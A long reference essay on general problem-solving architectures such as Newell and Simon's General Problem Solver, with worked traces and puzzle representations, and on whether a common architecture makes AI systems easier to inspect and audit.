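# General problem-solving architectures for AI and whether a common architecture makes systems easier to inspect

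## What a common problem-solving architecture is, and what it means to inspect one

A general problem-solving architecture is the fixed part of a computer system that can work on many kinds of problem once someone gives it the relevant knowledge. AI researchers have built such architectures since 1957, when Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon began work on the General Problem Solver. These architectures now range from rule-based models of human thought to software agents built around language models. Their designers mostly wanted to use one set of mechanisms for many tasks instead of writing a new program for each.

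A shared design could also make AI systems easier to inspect. An auditor who has learned to examine one system's goals, reasoning and behaviour should find it easier to examine those of others with the same design. Whether this holds depends a good deal on what the systems share and on what the auditor is trying to find out.

### Problems, states and operators

The University of Edinburgh's *Problem Solving by Searching* follows the standard textbook form, in which a problem has an initial state, a set of actions that lead from state to state, a goal test, and a path cost, which is the sum of the step costs. Actions are also called operators, and the states and operators together make up the problem space.

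Loyola Marymount University's teaching notes on search include a small puzzle with a two-gallon jug and a one-gallon jug, neither of which has measuring marks. Both start empty, and the task is to get exactly one gallon into the larger jug. The problem space has six states, from (0,0) to (2,1), where the first number is the gallons in the large jug and the second is the gallons in the small one. It has six operators: fill either jug, empty either jug, or pour either into the other. The goal test succeeds at (1,0) and (1,1).

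The problem has two short solutions. Filling the small jug and pouring it into the large one gives (0,0) → (0,1) → (1,0). Filling the large jug and pouring from it until the small one is full gives (0,0) → (2,0) → (1,1). The two are equally good if every step counts the same, but the first is better if the aim is to draw less water from the tap, because it uses one gallon instead of two. The whole space contains only 18 possible moves, so a program can try them all. Chess has far too many moves for that, so a program needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb that narrow the search without guaranteeing a solution.

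Unlike most problems, the jug puzzle is already in a form a solver can use. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that most problems in the world are ill structured and become well structured only as someone prepares them for a problem solver. His example is an architect designing a house, who starts with no definite test for a finished design and no closed list of forms or materials. Even a well-defined puzzle leaves choices about how to represent it. Laird and Rosenbloom's *In Pursuit of Mind* (1992), a survey of Newell's research, uses the sum DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, in which each letter stands for a digit. The puzzle gets easier if the states include the carries between columns. Someone has to decide whether to include them before the search begins, and a record of the search will not contain the reasons for that decision.

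### Architecture and content

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) defines an agent's architecture as the parts that stay constant over time and across domains. These are its memories, the form in which those memories hold their elements, and the processes that use and alter them. The beliefs and knowledge in the memories at a given moment are content. The paper compares an architecture to a building, whose foundation and rooms stay the same while the owner moves the furniture. In a program for the jug puzzle, the architecture would be a store for the current state, a store for the goal, and a routine that picks and applies operators. The six pouring rules and the one-gallon test would be content, and a programmer could replace them with the rules of a sliding-tile puzzle without changing the routine.

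An architecture in this sense constrains its users more than what programmers ordinarily call software architecture. According to Langley's *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (2017), it makes strong assumptions about how knowledge is represented and includes a programming language for writing that knowledge down. With these constraints, an auditor knows what form a goal will take before inspecting the system. A stable structure also helps. In ACT-R and Soar, two long-lived architectures for modelling thought, learning cannot modify the modules or the connections between them (*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, 2022), so a map of the modules stays valid as the system's knowledge grows.

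The line between architecture and content varies because designers differ over how much to build in. Langley and colleagues compare this to buildings, some of which have fitted shelves where others have bookcases. An auditor can check a built-in ability once for the whole design, but has to check an ability supplied as knowledge separately in each system.

The distinction also applies to systems that nobody programs rule by rule, such as neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, combines them and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs suit the task. The layout of the units is the architecture, and the trained weights are the content. A language model is a neural network trained on a lot of text to predict what comes next, and it can write answers, plans or computer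 code by predicting repeatedly.

"General architecture" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean one system that handles many tasks, as the General Problem Solver was meant to do, or one design used to build many systems. A laboratory could train a single network to answer questions about both law and cookery and never reuse its design, while a dozen firms could each build a narrow adviser on the same rule interpreter. The hope of easier audits rests on the shared design. A system that handles many tasks may even be harder to audit, because the auditor has more situations to consider.

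### Common and explicit designs

An architecture that many systems share is not necessarily readable. An explicit architecture stores goals and steps as separate, labelled items that a person can look up, and an architecture can be explicit even if only one system uses it.

| | Explicit | Not explicit |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | An expert-system shell: a rule interpreter that different teams fill with their own rules | The transformer: the network layout behind most current language models |
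| **One-off** | The Logic Theorist: a program of 1956 that proved theorems in propositional logic | A trained network whose unusual layout one team devised for one task |

The Logic Theorist shows that a program can be quite readable without sharing a design with other programs. It treated theorems as states and ways of transforming them as operators, but according to Laird and Rosenbloom, all its methods and knowledge were specific to one branch of logic.

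Mixed cases are common. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes present-day agents as generative models that propose actions within ordinary software, which validates, carries out, limits and records the proposals. The software can be explicit even though the model is not.

The table separates explicitness from sharing so that the benefits of one aren't credited to the other. *Theorem-Grounded Execution Ontologies for Interpretable Machine Reasoning* (2026) presents a reasoning system with labelled stages, including theorem assignment, operator selection, state transition and goal achievement. When the system fails, its developers can see at which stage it failed, whereas an ordinary benchmark would give them only an accuracy figure. The labels make the system easier to inspect, and they would help just as much if nobody else adopted the design. Showing a benefit from sharing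 would require comparing several systems that use one design with several equally explicit systems that each have their own.

### What an inspector wants to know

A system is inspectable if an outsider can find out, correctly and with reasonable effort, what it aims at, how it reached a decision, or what it will do. The jug puzzle is enough to show that these are separate achievements.

Suppose a program stores its goal test in a plain line, "large jug holds one gallon", but a trained network picks the moves. An auditor can read the goal but can't easily tell why the program filled the large jug first or which of the two solutions it will use next time.

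Now suppose the goal test is hidden and the program logs the options it considered, the scores it gave them and the moves it made, ending at (1,0). The auditor can follow every step and still not know the goal, because the run fits "one gallon in the large jug" and "one gallon in total" equally well. If the program started from (1,1), it would stop at once under the first goal but would have to get rid of a gallon under the second.

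An auditor may know only how the program behaves. If the program always responds to a given state in the same way, the auditor can predict everything it will do with these jugs from six trials, one starting from each state. But the auditor couldn't tell from the results whether the program searched towards a stored goal or looked up its next move in a list that contained no goal. The method also depends on there being only six states.

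The words "correctly" and "at reasonable cost" need care in practice. *AgentArcEval* (2025), a method for evaluating the architecture of agents built on large trained models, proposes to measure transparency by the percentage of users who can understand an agent's explanations and by the time it takes to generate and deliver them. Both are worth measuring, but a fluent, false explanation could score well on both. *Auditable Agents* (2026) proposes a disclosure card with six questions for developers to answer, the last being what happens when the assumptions behind the logging fail. That question belongs on any such card because an auditor who relies on a log also relies on the system that wrote it.

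Inspecting a system in this sense does not include controlling it. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2016) criticises the habit of equating seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it, and lists ten limitations of transparency as an ideal.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

Philosophers of science have encountered a version of this problem because scientists depend on programs that no one can follow completely. Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, argues that partial transparency is worth having where full transparency is out of reach. She considers only opacity that remains even for skilled people with full access, not opacity due to secrecy or a reader's lack of training.

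Functional transparency, in Creel's terms, is knowledge of which algorithm a program carries out, that is, the high-level rules that turn input into output. Climate models lose this transparency as programmers add kludges, which are local fixes that keep the model running but have no theoretical motive. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Reading every line may not be enough to gain it, because the difficulty often lies in how the parts interact. Run transparency is knowledge of what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. For example, studying the algorithm or the code won't reveal that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope.

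Creel holds that each kind can occur without the others. A person who has a small network's weights and an image could trace every unit's response and predict how the network will classify the image, and still not know why it classifies images correctly. She also notes that a learning system involves at least two algorithms, the one that guides the learning and the one that the system learns. Networks with the same layout and training method share the training algorithm, but what each network has learned is content that someone has to discover separately.

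Her categories describe what a person knows about a computation, so they don't correspond one-to-one with the auditor's questions about goals, reasoning and behaviour. A detailed account of one run helps an auditor reconstruct one decision, and knowledge of the algorithm helps them predict the response to new input. An auditor with both may still not know the program's goal. For example, they may know that the program always takes the option with the highest score, but not what the score measures.

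### The claim as an argument

The claim that a common architecture makes systems easier to inspect depends on several assumptions. The following reconstruction of the claim and the names of its premises are original to this reference.

1. Location: in systems with a common architecture, goals and reasoning steps sit in the same known places.
2. Legibility: a person can put what sits in those places into terms that people understand.
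3. Causal role: what an inspector reads there is what produces the behaviour.
4. Transfer: tools and findings from one system of a given architecture hold for the next.

Conclusion: audits of such systems are cheaper and more reliable than audits of systems that each have a design of their own.

The location premise would fail if two systems with the same architecture stored the same sort of goal in different places, or if nobody could identify where the goal was stored. Creel discusses a similar case involving DeepDream, Google's tool for drawing what an image-recognition network detects. Its pictures of dumbbells included arms. Researchers could find out which units responded to arms and which to dumbbells, but they could not easily tell which group of units to repair, because the groups have fuzzy boundaries. The usual remedy is to retrain the network, perhaps on pictures of dumbbells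 without arms.

A reader may be able to locate a change in a system's reasoning without being able to inspect the system in other ways. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a language-model agent with an added component that detects changes in the rules of the agent's task. When the rules change, the component writes a timestamped entry, adds a state to the agent's map of the situation and notifies the model. A reader can then see when the agent revised its map, but the paper explicitly does not claim that this makes the model transparent.

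If competent readers have the right items in front of them but cannot say what the items mean, or give incompatible accounts of them, that is strong evidence against legibility. The medical diagnosis systems that Creel discusses weigh hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and contain no reasons in a form that a doctor would recognise. Written rules are more legible, but only up to a point. In the mid-1970s Newell's group was thinking about systems with tens of thousands of rules, and according to Laird and Rosenbloom, one of its worries was how a human could understand even thousands.

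To test whether a stored goal or a recorded reason helps produce a system's behaviour, an experimenter can change it and watch what the system does. If the system carries on as before, the item was not producing the behaviour. Some explanations can't be tested this way. LIME, a program that explains individual decisions of a trained classifier, fits a simple model to the classifier's answers for inputs close to a single case. It might report "sneeze, headache, no fatigue" as grounds for a diagnosis of flu. The list can expose a strange correlation, and doctors can use it, but Creel stresses that the classifier never builds such a list to reach the diagnosis.

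The agent with the rule-change monitor is a harder case. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* reports that the monitor's signal had 100% sensitivity and a positive predictive value of 97.1% (the share of signals that proved right), and treats the signal as a necessary and nearly sufficient condition for the agent's successful adaptation. These figures measure how closely the signal and successful adaptation coincide, which is weaker evidence than an intervention would provide. The language model without the monitor still adapted in 73.3% of the episodes in one test condition. The log entry therefore marks the event reliably, but it is unclear how much of the adaptation the model would have managed without the monitor.

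Transfer would fail if a method that interprets one system correctly gave wrong answers about a second system with the same architecture. There is reason to expect some such failures, because programs can carry out the same algorithm with quite different arrangements of parts, and different networks may classify in different patterns. Sharing an architecture can also hide faults. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey ran the same model in two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. The comparison, which would have been impossible if everyone had used one package, uncovered coding errors that Creel reports were previously unknown to the field.

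Even if all four premises hold, the effort saved depends on how much of an audit goes into learning the design. Let F be the effort of learning to read a design, and c the effort of checking the content of one system. Auditing n systems with unrelated designs takes n(F + c), while auditing n systems that share a design takes F + nc, a saving of (n − 1)F. If each system contains a few dozen rules, F is most of the effort and the saving is large. If it contains thousands of rules or billions of weights, c dominates and the hundredth audit takes nearly as much effort as the first. The reliability of an audit depends instead on legibility and causal role, and a one-off program can have both. If a common design lacks them, auditors can easily repeat the same misreading across every system that uses it.

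## The General Problem Solver and its visible record of goals

The General Problem Solver (GPS) is an early example of an architecture that is both common and explicit, because one core program served more than one task and stored every goal as a labelled record. Newell, Shaw and Simon developed it from the Logic Theorist and used it to explore general mechanisms of problem solving and to study how people solve problems. Their *Report on a general problem-solving program* (1959) describes only the top level of its organisation. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) gives the detail in a manual of about 150 pages, written for readers who already knew the programming language and the earlier papers. Newell explains in the preface that the many publications on GPS had never given a completely adequate account of its internal structure.

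GPS was a series of programs. GPS-1 ran on JOHNNIAC, a RAND Corporation computer with 4,096 words of fast memory, and soon outgrew it. The team rewrote it for the IBM 704, 709 and 7090, which had about eight times as much fast memory, and called the result GPS-2-1. It did almost exactly what GPS-1 did but was organised substantially differently. The team reorganised the program a little further in GPS-2-2, the subject of the guide, and by 1963 GPS-2-3 and GPS-2-4 also existed.

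### Means-ends analysis

GPS solves problems by means-ends analysis. It compares the current object with the goal object, picks a difference, and looks for an operator that tends to remove differences of that kind. If the operator can't be applied to the object, GPS treats the mismatch as another difference and tries to remove it first. The method is a heuristic because removing one difference may introduce others.

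The alternative, trying every possibility, was impractical for logic. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) estimated that its main exhaustive method would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

GPS has three types of goal, each with its own main method:

- **Transform object A into object B.** GPS matches A against B, part by part. If it finds no difference, it has attained the goal. If it finds one, it sets up a goal to reduce that difference. When this produces a modified object A′, GPS sets up another goal, to transform A′ into B.
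- **Reduce difference D between A and B.** GPS looks for an operator relevant to D and sets up a goal to apply it to A.
- **Apply operator Q to A.** An operator usually has a condition, which is a pattern that A must fit, and a product, which is the pattern of the result. If A fits the condition, GPS fills in the product and has a new object. If not, it sets up a goal to reduce the difference between A and the condition, and then tries Q again on the modified object.

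Since each method can set up goals of the other types, a problem grows into a tree of goals. GPS chooses operators from the table of connections, which gives an ordered list of relevant operators for each type of difference. It handles a few minor differences without setting up a goal. For example, if a pattern contains a variable where the object contains a formula, GPS substitutes the formula for the variable.

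### One logic problem in ten goals

In Newell's example, GPS has to turn R·(−P⊃Q) into (Q∨P)·R. The dot means "and", ∨ means "or", − means "not" and ⊃ means "if … then", so the starting formula reads "R, and if not P then Q" and the target reads "Q or P, and R". The solution uses two rules. R1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or", and R6 turns A⊃B into −A∨B. GPS labels the target L0 and the starting formula L1, and numbers new formulas as it produces them.

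| Goal | Parent goal | What the goal is | What GPS does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Transform L1, R·(−P⊃Q), into L0, (Q∨P)·R | Finds a difference in position: R is on the left in L1 and on the right in L0 |
| 2 | 1 | Reduce the position difference | Selects R1 |
| 3 | 2 | Apply R1 to L1 | Produces L2, **(−P⊃Q)·R** |
| 4 | 1 | Transform L2 into L0 | Finds a difference in connective in the left part: ⊃ in L2, ∨ in L0 |
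| 5 | 4 | Reduce the connective difference | Selects R6 |
| 6 | 5 | Apply R6 to the left part of L2 | Produces L3, **(P∨Q)·R** |
| 7 | 4 | Transform L3 into L0 | Finds a difference in position in the left part: P∨Q in L3, Q∨P in L0 |
| 8 | 7 | Reduce the position difference | Selects R1 |
| 9 | 8 | Apply R1 to the left part of L3 | Produces L4, **(Q∨P)·R** |
| 10 | 7 | Transform L4 into L0 | Finds no difference |

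The first three goals show in most detail how GPS works. GPS matches L1 against L0 and finds that both formulas have "and" as their main connective, that neither is negated, and that P, Q and R occur once in each. The formulas differ only in position, and the table of connections lists rule R1 for that difference. GPS rejects the "or" form of the rule because the main connective of L1 is "and", then accepts the "and" form. It matches L1 against A·B, with R as A and (−P⊃Q) as B, and substitutes these into B·A to get L2. Before keeping L2, GPS checks that it has not already derived the same formula.

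In Goal 6, putting −P for A and Q for B in −A∨B gives −−P∨Q, and the two negations cancel to leave P∨Q. When Goal 10 succeeds, the success passes up to Goal 7, then to Goal 4 and Goal 1, and GPS stops.

Newell notes that this run is unusually smooth, since every operator worked immediately and GPS rejected no goals. *General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)*, a reference page that also names Soar among the later work built on GPS, shows a rougher run on the same problem. Its trace comes from Newell and Simon's 1972 book on human problem solving and has sixteen goals. Some of the extra goals appear because the trace lists matching a formula to a rule's condition as a separate goal. The others come from a false start. To change the connective in (−P⊃Q), GPS first tried R5, which converts between A∨B and −(−A·−B). Neither form of R5 fits a formula built with ⊃. GPS set up Goal 9 to reduce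 the mismatch, rejected it with the message "No easier than Goal 6", and went on to R6. GPS-2-2 would have screened out R5 before creating a goal for it, because its preliminary check requires the connectives of the rule and formula to match.

The two traces are a small early test of the transfer premise. Someone who has learned to read one can read the other with little trouble, because both consist of transform, reduce and apply goals. But part of the longer trace's extra length comes from differences in what each version records as a goal, so the length alone doesn't show that the problem was harder for the program.

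### How GPS rejects a goal

The message about Goal 6 comes from a test that GPS applies to goals of reducing a difference. A subgoal should be easier than the goals above it, because it is supposed to solve only part of the problem. GPS also tries to handle hard differences before easy ones, so a later difference should be easier than an earlier one. GPS therefore looks for an earlier goal of the same type and attempts the new goal only if its difference is easier or there is no earlier one to compare.

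In one of the three scoring schemes in GPS-2-2, the program decides which of two differences is easier by first comparing how deep they are in the formula. The deeper one counts as easier. If they are equally deep, the program uses a list that ranks the types of difference from hard to easy. In the worked example, GPS compared the connective difference of Goal 5, which was in the left part of the formula, with the position difference of Goal 2, which affected the whole formula. It rated Goal 5 as much better and went ahead.

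Other tests also prune the tree. GPS stops if it has used too many processing cycles or if the tree has become too deep. It also compares each new goal with those in memory and drops mere duplicates. If an identical goal has come up for a different purpose, GPS may pursue the new one and let the two goals share their results.

GPS can return to a goal it has rejected. When it runs out of other options, it can collect the untried and unfinished goals in the tree, choose the best one and try it, regardless of why it left that goal earlier. A reader who finds "goal rejected" in a trace therefore has to read on to find out whether GPS later returned to that goal.

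### The core and the task environment

None of the three methods refers to logic. Newell divides the program into a core and a task environment for each class of problems. The core deals only with objects, operators, differences and goals in general. The task environment contains the operators, the table of connections, the ranking of differences, and routines for comparing, reading and printing objects. In the terms used earlier, the core is architecture and the task environment is content, although the content includes program code as well as facts and rules.

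The core and the task environment work together to match two formulas. The core steps through the formulas and pairs their corresponding parts, and a routine from the task environment compares each pair and identifies any difference.

GPS-2-2 had two complete task environments. The one for logic had 25 operators, versions of twelve rules from O. K. Moore's experiments. The other was for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two, and cannibals must never outnumber missionaries on either bank. Its operators were boatloads, such as one missionary and one cannibal going from left to right.

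The guide gives the approximate space that each part took up in the computer's memory:

| Part of the program | Words of memory |
|---|---|
| Core | 4,700 |
| Logic task environment | 2,100 |
| Missionaries and cannibals task environment | 900 |
| Input, output and monitoring | 1,100 |
| Programming language and additions to it | 7,200 |
| Working space for goals and expressions | 16,000 |

By these figures, two separate programs, each with its own core, would have contained roughly 12,400 words of core and task material. GPS-2-2, which used one core for both tasks, contained 7,700. An auditor would therefore have had 4,700 fewer words to read, though words of memory are only a crude measure of the effort of auditing.

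The division was less clean than it appears in the table. The missionaries and cannibals task sometimes ran under a special top-level routine, which Newell wrote in a fairly general form but never tried on any other task. Adding a new task also required detailed knowledge of the program. Newell works through the example of trigonometry, which he chose because it resembles logic, and finds that the designer would still have to write several substantial routines and settle some awkward questions of representation. One is whether a minus sign belongs to a single term or joins two terms, and the answer affects several other parts of the task environment. Two tasks are weak evidence of generality, and George Ernst and Newell later tested GPS on more.

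### What a goal record holds

GPS works on one goal at a time and keeps the name of that goal in a fixed memory cell. The name leads to a list of labelled attributes, which takes up 100 to 150 words of memory. For a reduce goal such as Goal 5, an inspector could look up:

- the desired situation: the type of goal, the two expressions and the difference to reduce;
- the state of the attempt: whether GPS has tried the goal, with what result, and which operators it has used;
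- the parent goal and any subgoals;
- the methods available, each marked as untried, unfinished, finished or blocked.

The records are this complete because GPS often leaves a goal and comes back to it. Newell required that the program be able to pick any goal at any moment, start work from its record alone, and fit the result into the rest of the solution. An inspector therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the circumstances in which GPS set up the goal either. GPS never erases a goal, and when memory runs short it moves most of the record to auxiliary storage.

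This example supports the location premise about as strongly as any could. The causal premise also holds for these records, because the program reads them to decide what to do. An experimenter could check this by changing the target in the worked example to (P∨Q)·R. GPS should then produce the same L2 and L3 and stop at Goal 7, where it would find no difference.

The organisation of the program also makes its decisions visible. Newell kept all important decisions, such as whether to attempt a subgoal, in a few high-level routines. A lower routine does its job and leaves a symbol, called a signal, that stands for what happened, such as a match finding a difference or a subgoal succeeding. The high-level routine reads the signal and chooses the next step. Newell had to split methods that could have been continuous routines into lists of segments, so that control could return to the high-level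 routines between segments. He concedes that the result is rather confusing until one understands the convention. The published papers had described the methods as ordinary subroutines, so someone who relied on them would have misunderstood where GPS-2-2 made its decisions.

### What the trace showed and what it left out

GPS printed a trace as it worked. The first time it attempted a goal, it printed the goal's depth in the tree, its number, a phrase defining it, its parent goal and the number of processing cycles so far. It also printed each new formula and messages for major events, such as the rejection of a goal or an operator. It printed signals between these lines. Newell says a reader can use the signals and the program's flow diagrams to follow what GPS did throughout a run.

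One kind of line is much easier to read than the other. "Change position on L1 to L0" makes sense to anyone who knows what L1 and L0 are, while a row of signals such as S50 and S12 makes sense only to someone with the guide at hand. The readable phrase was added for printing. Inside the program, the difference is the symbol D9, which has no information attached to it. D9 gets its meaning partly from the routine that detects it and partly from the operators that the table of connections lists for it. If a programmer had mistakenly given D9 the printed name "change grouping", GPS would have solved the problem in the same way, but the trace would have misled its readers. The goal record helps determine what the program does, but the English phrase for it does not, so an inspector has to check that the two agree.

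The trace was also selective. The programming system had two versions of each branching instruction, only one of which printed the signal it acted on, and the programmers chose which version to use at each point.

Some of the most important reasons never appeared in the trace because GPS did not contain them. GPS could print that one difference was no easier than another, but not why the ranking ordered them that way. It could print that it had selected R6 to change a connective, but not why R6 was listed for connectives or came before or after some other rule. Programmers had written both the ranking and the table. Newell acknowledges that each of the programmers' three schemes for scoring goals arose from experience with particular situations, and that none seemed appreciably better than the others.

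Omissions from the table are especially hard to spot. If a programmer had left out R6, GPS would probably have got stuck at Goal 5. The trace would have shown a failed search for a relevant operator, but not that a suitable rule existed. To discover that, an auditor would have to compare the table with the full list of operators, and so inspect the task environment as well as the run.

Predicting a run was harder than following it afterwards, as Newell and colleagues point out about the Logic Theorist. They had written the program and knew exactly what was in its memory at the start, so in principle they could work out everything it would do. In practice, they say, the only way to get detailed predictions was to carry out the program by hand.

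### Comparing traces with people thinking aloud

Newell and Simon also used traces as evidence about human thought. They treated a program as a theory of how someone solves problems, and compared its printed steps with a protocol, a record of what a person said while working on the same sort of problem. Newell and colleagues distinguish thinking aloud from introspection because a person thinking aloud is not asked for a theory of their own mind. What the person says is behaviour, like circling an answer on a test, and the experimenter still has to infer the processes behind it.

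Newell and colleagues compared the Logic Theorist with people only qualitatively. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's classic work of symbolic logic, and the order of the theorems made a large difference. It proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds with the earlier theorems in memory, failed with only the axioms, and succeeded in fifteen minutes with the axioms and one helpful theorem as a hint. Newell and colleagues say that experimenters can easily reproduce such effects with people. The resemblance is real but weak, since many quite different programs would also benefit from a hint.

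A closer comparison required people and the program to work on the same problems. In 1958 they did not, because Moore and his colleague Scarvia Anderson had given their subjects somewhat different logic problems from those the program could handle. Newell and colleagues were then repeating and extending these experiments, and modifying their program to predict the subjects' behaviour in detail. The logic task in GPS-2-2 uses Moore's rules and problems.

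GPS needed a good deal of adjustment to match the human subjects. GPS-2-2 contains several alternative routines for comparing logic formulas, which Newell explains as attempts to fit the program to different protocols. The mismatch was more basic in the missionaries and cannibals task. People often remembered only the starting position, the current one and the one they had just left, whereas GPS normally kept every position it had reached. The special top-level routine for this task was meant to imitate the human situation by working only from the current position. People also made a characteristic mistake when checking that the missionaries were safe. They might check the left bank and the bank the boat was heading for, and so miss the right bank when the boat was going left. Newell wrote the safety checks so that GPS could make the same mistake.

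The guide gives no rate of agreement between traces and protocols, so it is hard to judge how closely they matched. The adjustments show that a trace was detailed enough to reveal specific disagreements with human behaviour, which a vaguer theory would have concealed. But when researchers alter a program to fit a protocol, its agreement with that protocol is no longer an independent test. An independent test would require a new subject, or the same subject on a new problem, with the program unchanged.

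Even a very close match would not show that the person and the program work in the same way, a standard objection that Newell and colleagues acknowledge. They reply that a fully specified mechanism that can produce the behaviour is strong evidence for a theory, particularly when the only other fully specified mechanism is exhaustive search. Their argument is therefore weaker when there are more serious rival mechanisms.

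For someone inspecting GPS, the comparison with people is mainly relevant to how readable its trace is. If people working on the same problems talk about differences and subgoals, other people will probably find a trace in those terms easy to follow. Whether the trace is accurate is a separate question, and it is easier to answer for the machine than for a person. Newell and colleagues observe that researchers can determine exactly how a program's printout corresponds to its internal processes. They cannot do the same for someone thinking aloud.

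## How general one method can be, and where the specific knowledge goes

*Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) describes an attempt to extend GPS beyond the two tasks of GPS-2-2. The book *GPS* (1969), a revision of a 1966 thesis, covers the work at length. Ernst and Newell tried the new version on eleven tasks. Seven were puzzles: missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, measuring water with jugs, a father and two sons crossing a river, a monkey trying to reach bananas, three coins to turn over, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other four were symbolic integration, proving theorems in first-order logic, parsing sentences, and continuing a series of letters.

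GPS solved all of them except the bridges problem, which asks for a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Euler proved in the eighteenth century that no such walk exists. The problems were mostly small, so the results are better evidence that GPS could handle many kinds of problems than that it could solve hard ones.

Covering this range required changes to how GPS represented tasks. In logic, the goal is a particular formula, but in integration it is any expression without an integral sign, which nobody can write down as a single target without already knowing the answer. The new version could therefore accept a description of what counts as a solution. It also needed different forms of operator for rewriting a formula and for moving objects in a puzzle.

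Ernst and Newell concluded that a general problem solver needs a representation general enough to express many tasks but specific enough for its methods to use. These requirements conflict. Program code can express any operator, but GPS could do little with code except run it, whereas it could use an explicit condition to set up subgoals. Explicit conditions also help an auditor for the same reason.

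Even with a suitable representation, GPS's programmers still had to supply the differences, their ranking and the table of connections. These contain much of the knowledge of how to solve a problem.

In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the task is to move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. Suppose the differences are the discs on the wrong peg. If the programmer ranks the largest disc as the hardest, GPS tries to move that disc first, finds smaller discs in the way and sets up subgoals to clear them, which leads straight to a solution. If the programmer ranks the smallest disc as the hardest, the same core program puts it on the target peg and then has to take it off again to get the others underneath.

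Simon agrees that much of the effort goes into giving problems a structure, but he argues that some of the work must lie in the search. He repeats a reply that he and Newell had made to the objection that the person who prepares the problem does all the real work. If that were true, only the first of a series of similar tasks would be a problem for anyone, because the later ones would need no new preparation, but people do find the later ones difficult.

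### Weak methods

Means-ends analysis is a weak method, which means it needs little knowledge of the task. *In Pursuit of Mind* dates Newell's work on weak methods to 1969. Breadth-first search and hill climbing are also weak methods. Breadth-first search tries every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on. Hill climbing makes whichever move brings the state closer to the goal.

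Weak methods apply widely but often perform badly. In the jug puzzle, hill climbing could measure progress by how far the large jug is from holding one gallon. The large jug starts empty, one gallon short. Filling it puts it one gallon over, and filling the small jug doesn't change the large one. Neither move is an improvement, so a program that accepts only improvements never leaves the starting state. Breadth-first search finds a solution in two moves, but the number of move sequences grows so quickly that the method is impractical for large problems.

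*EASe*, a study of search combined with learned episodes, describes a general difficulty with weak methods, which search too little when constrained and take too long when unconstrained. Its remedy is to run an unconstrained method on simple problems, store the resulting episodes, and use them to guide a constrained method on harder problems. The knowledge that strengthens the method is again content, but here the program collects it itself.

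In *A Universal Weak Method*, Laird and Newell tried to explain why these methods turn up in so many AI systems. They proposed a single way of organising knowledge that would produce search behaviour suited to the task knowledge available to the system. A core program stays the same, and small additions to it produce the different methods. In the jug puzzle, a system with only the operators and a goal test would search blindly. Adding a rule that compares two states and prefers the better one would produce hill climbing, without anyone having to program it as a separate routine or instruct the system to use it.

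This keeps the design simple, but it complicates the premise that a common architecture puts each part of a system in a known place. An auditor knows where to find the operators, the goal test and the comparison rule. But the method isn't stored separately, because it results from how these items combine, so the auditor has to work it out from the rules or watch the system run.

### Six ways to state one puzzle

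The representation of a problem can matter even more than the method. In *On Representations of Problems of Reasoning about Actions*, Amarel starts with an ordinary verbal statement of the missionaries and cannibals problem and reformulates it five times. In his version, cannibals must not outnumber missionaries in the boat or on the banks, and he considers larger groups and larger boats.

Amarel's first formal version stays close to the story. It names each person, records where everyone is, and has separate moves for boarding, crossing and getting out. He then proves that if both banks are safe before and after a crossing, the boat must be safe too. A program can therefore drop the check on the boat and treat boarding, crossing and getting out as one move.

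The next version replaces the named people with three numbers: the missionaries on the left bank, the cannibals on the left bank, and 1 or 0 for a boat on the left or right. The puzzle starts at (3,3,1) and ends at (0,0,0). With N missionaries and N cannibals there are 2(N + 1)² states, or 32 for the usual puzzle. Both banks are safe only if the left bank has all the missionaries, none of them, or equal numbers of missionaries and cannibals. Ten combinations of people meet this condition, and the boat can be on either side, so 20 of the 32 states are safe.

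| What the program considers | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Named people, who may be on either bank or in the boat | 992 |
| Named people, on the banks only | 128 |
| Numbers of people instead of names | 32 |
| Safe states only | 20 |
| States in Amarel's graph of the search | 15 |
| States reached in the first five crossings | 8 |
| States needed with Amarel's larger moves | at most 7 |

Amarel gives the formulas behind the figures of 32 and 7, and the other counts follow from his definitions and his graph.

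One of the four shortest solutions is (3,3,1) → (3,1,0) → (3,2,1) → (3,0,0) → (3,1,1) → (1,1,0) → (2,2,1) → (0,2,0) → (0,3,1) → (0,1,0) → (0,2,1) → (0,0,0). People often get stuck at the sixth crossing, which brings a missionary and a cannibal back to the left bank. It looks like a step backwards, so they don't consider it, although the only alternative is to undo the previous crossing. A computer can easily solve this version by trying every possibility.

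Amarel also noticed that the puzzle is the same backwards. Replacing each state (M,C,B) with (3−M, 3−C, 1−B) and reversing the order turns any valid solution into another valid solution. A program therefore needs to search only the first five crossings, which lead to (1,1,0). The sixth crossing joins this state to its mirror image, (2,2,1), and the program can copy the rest from the first half in reverse. This halves the depth of the search.

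Amarel arrived at the last reformulation by drawing the states as points on a grid, where the safe ones form a Z. He defined larger moves that travel along or between the strokes of the Z, each standing for a known routine of ordinary crossings. One of his examples has nine missionaries and one cannibal on the left bank, eight cannibals on the right, and a boat for four, and the two groups have to change places. Three large moves solve the problem in 15 crossings, and the alternatives take 21 and 27. For a boat that holds k people, the new space has at most 5 + k states, however many people there are. With a hundred missionaries, a hundred cannibals and a boat for four, the program would have to consider at most nine states instead of 20,402.

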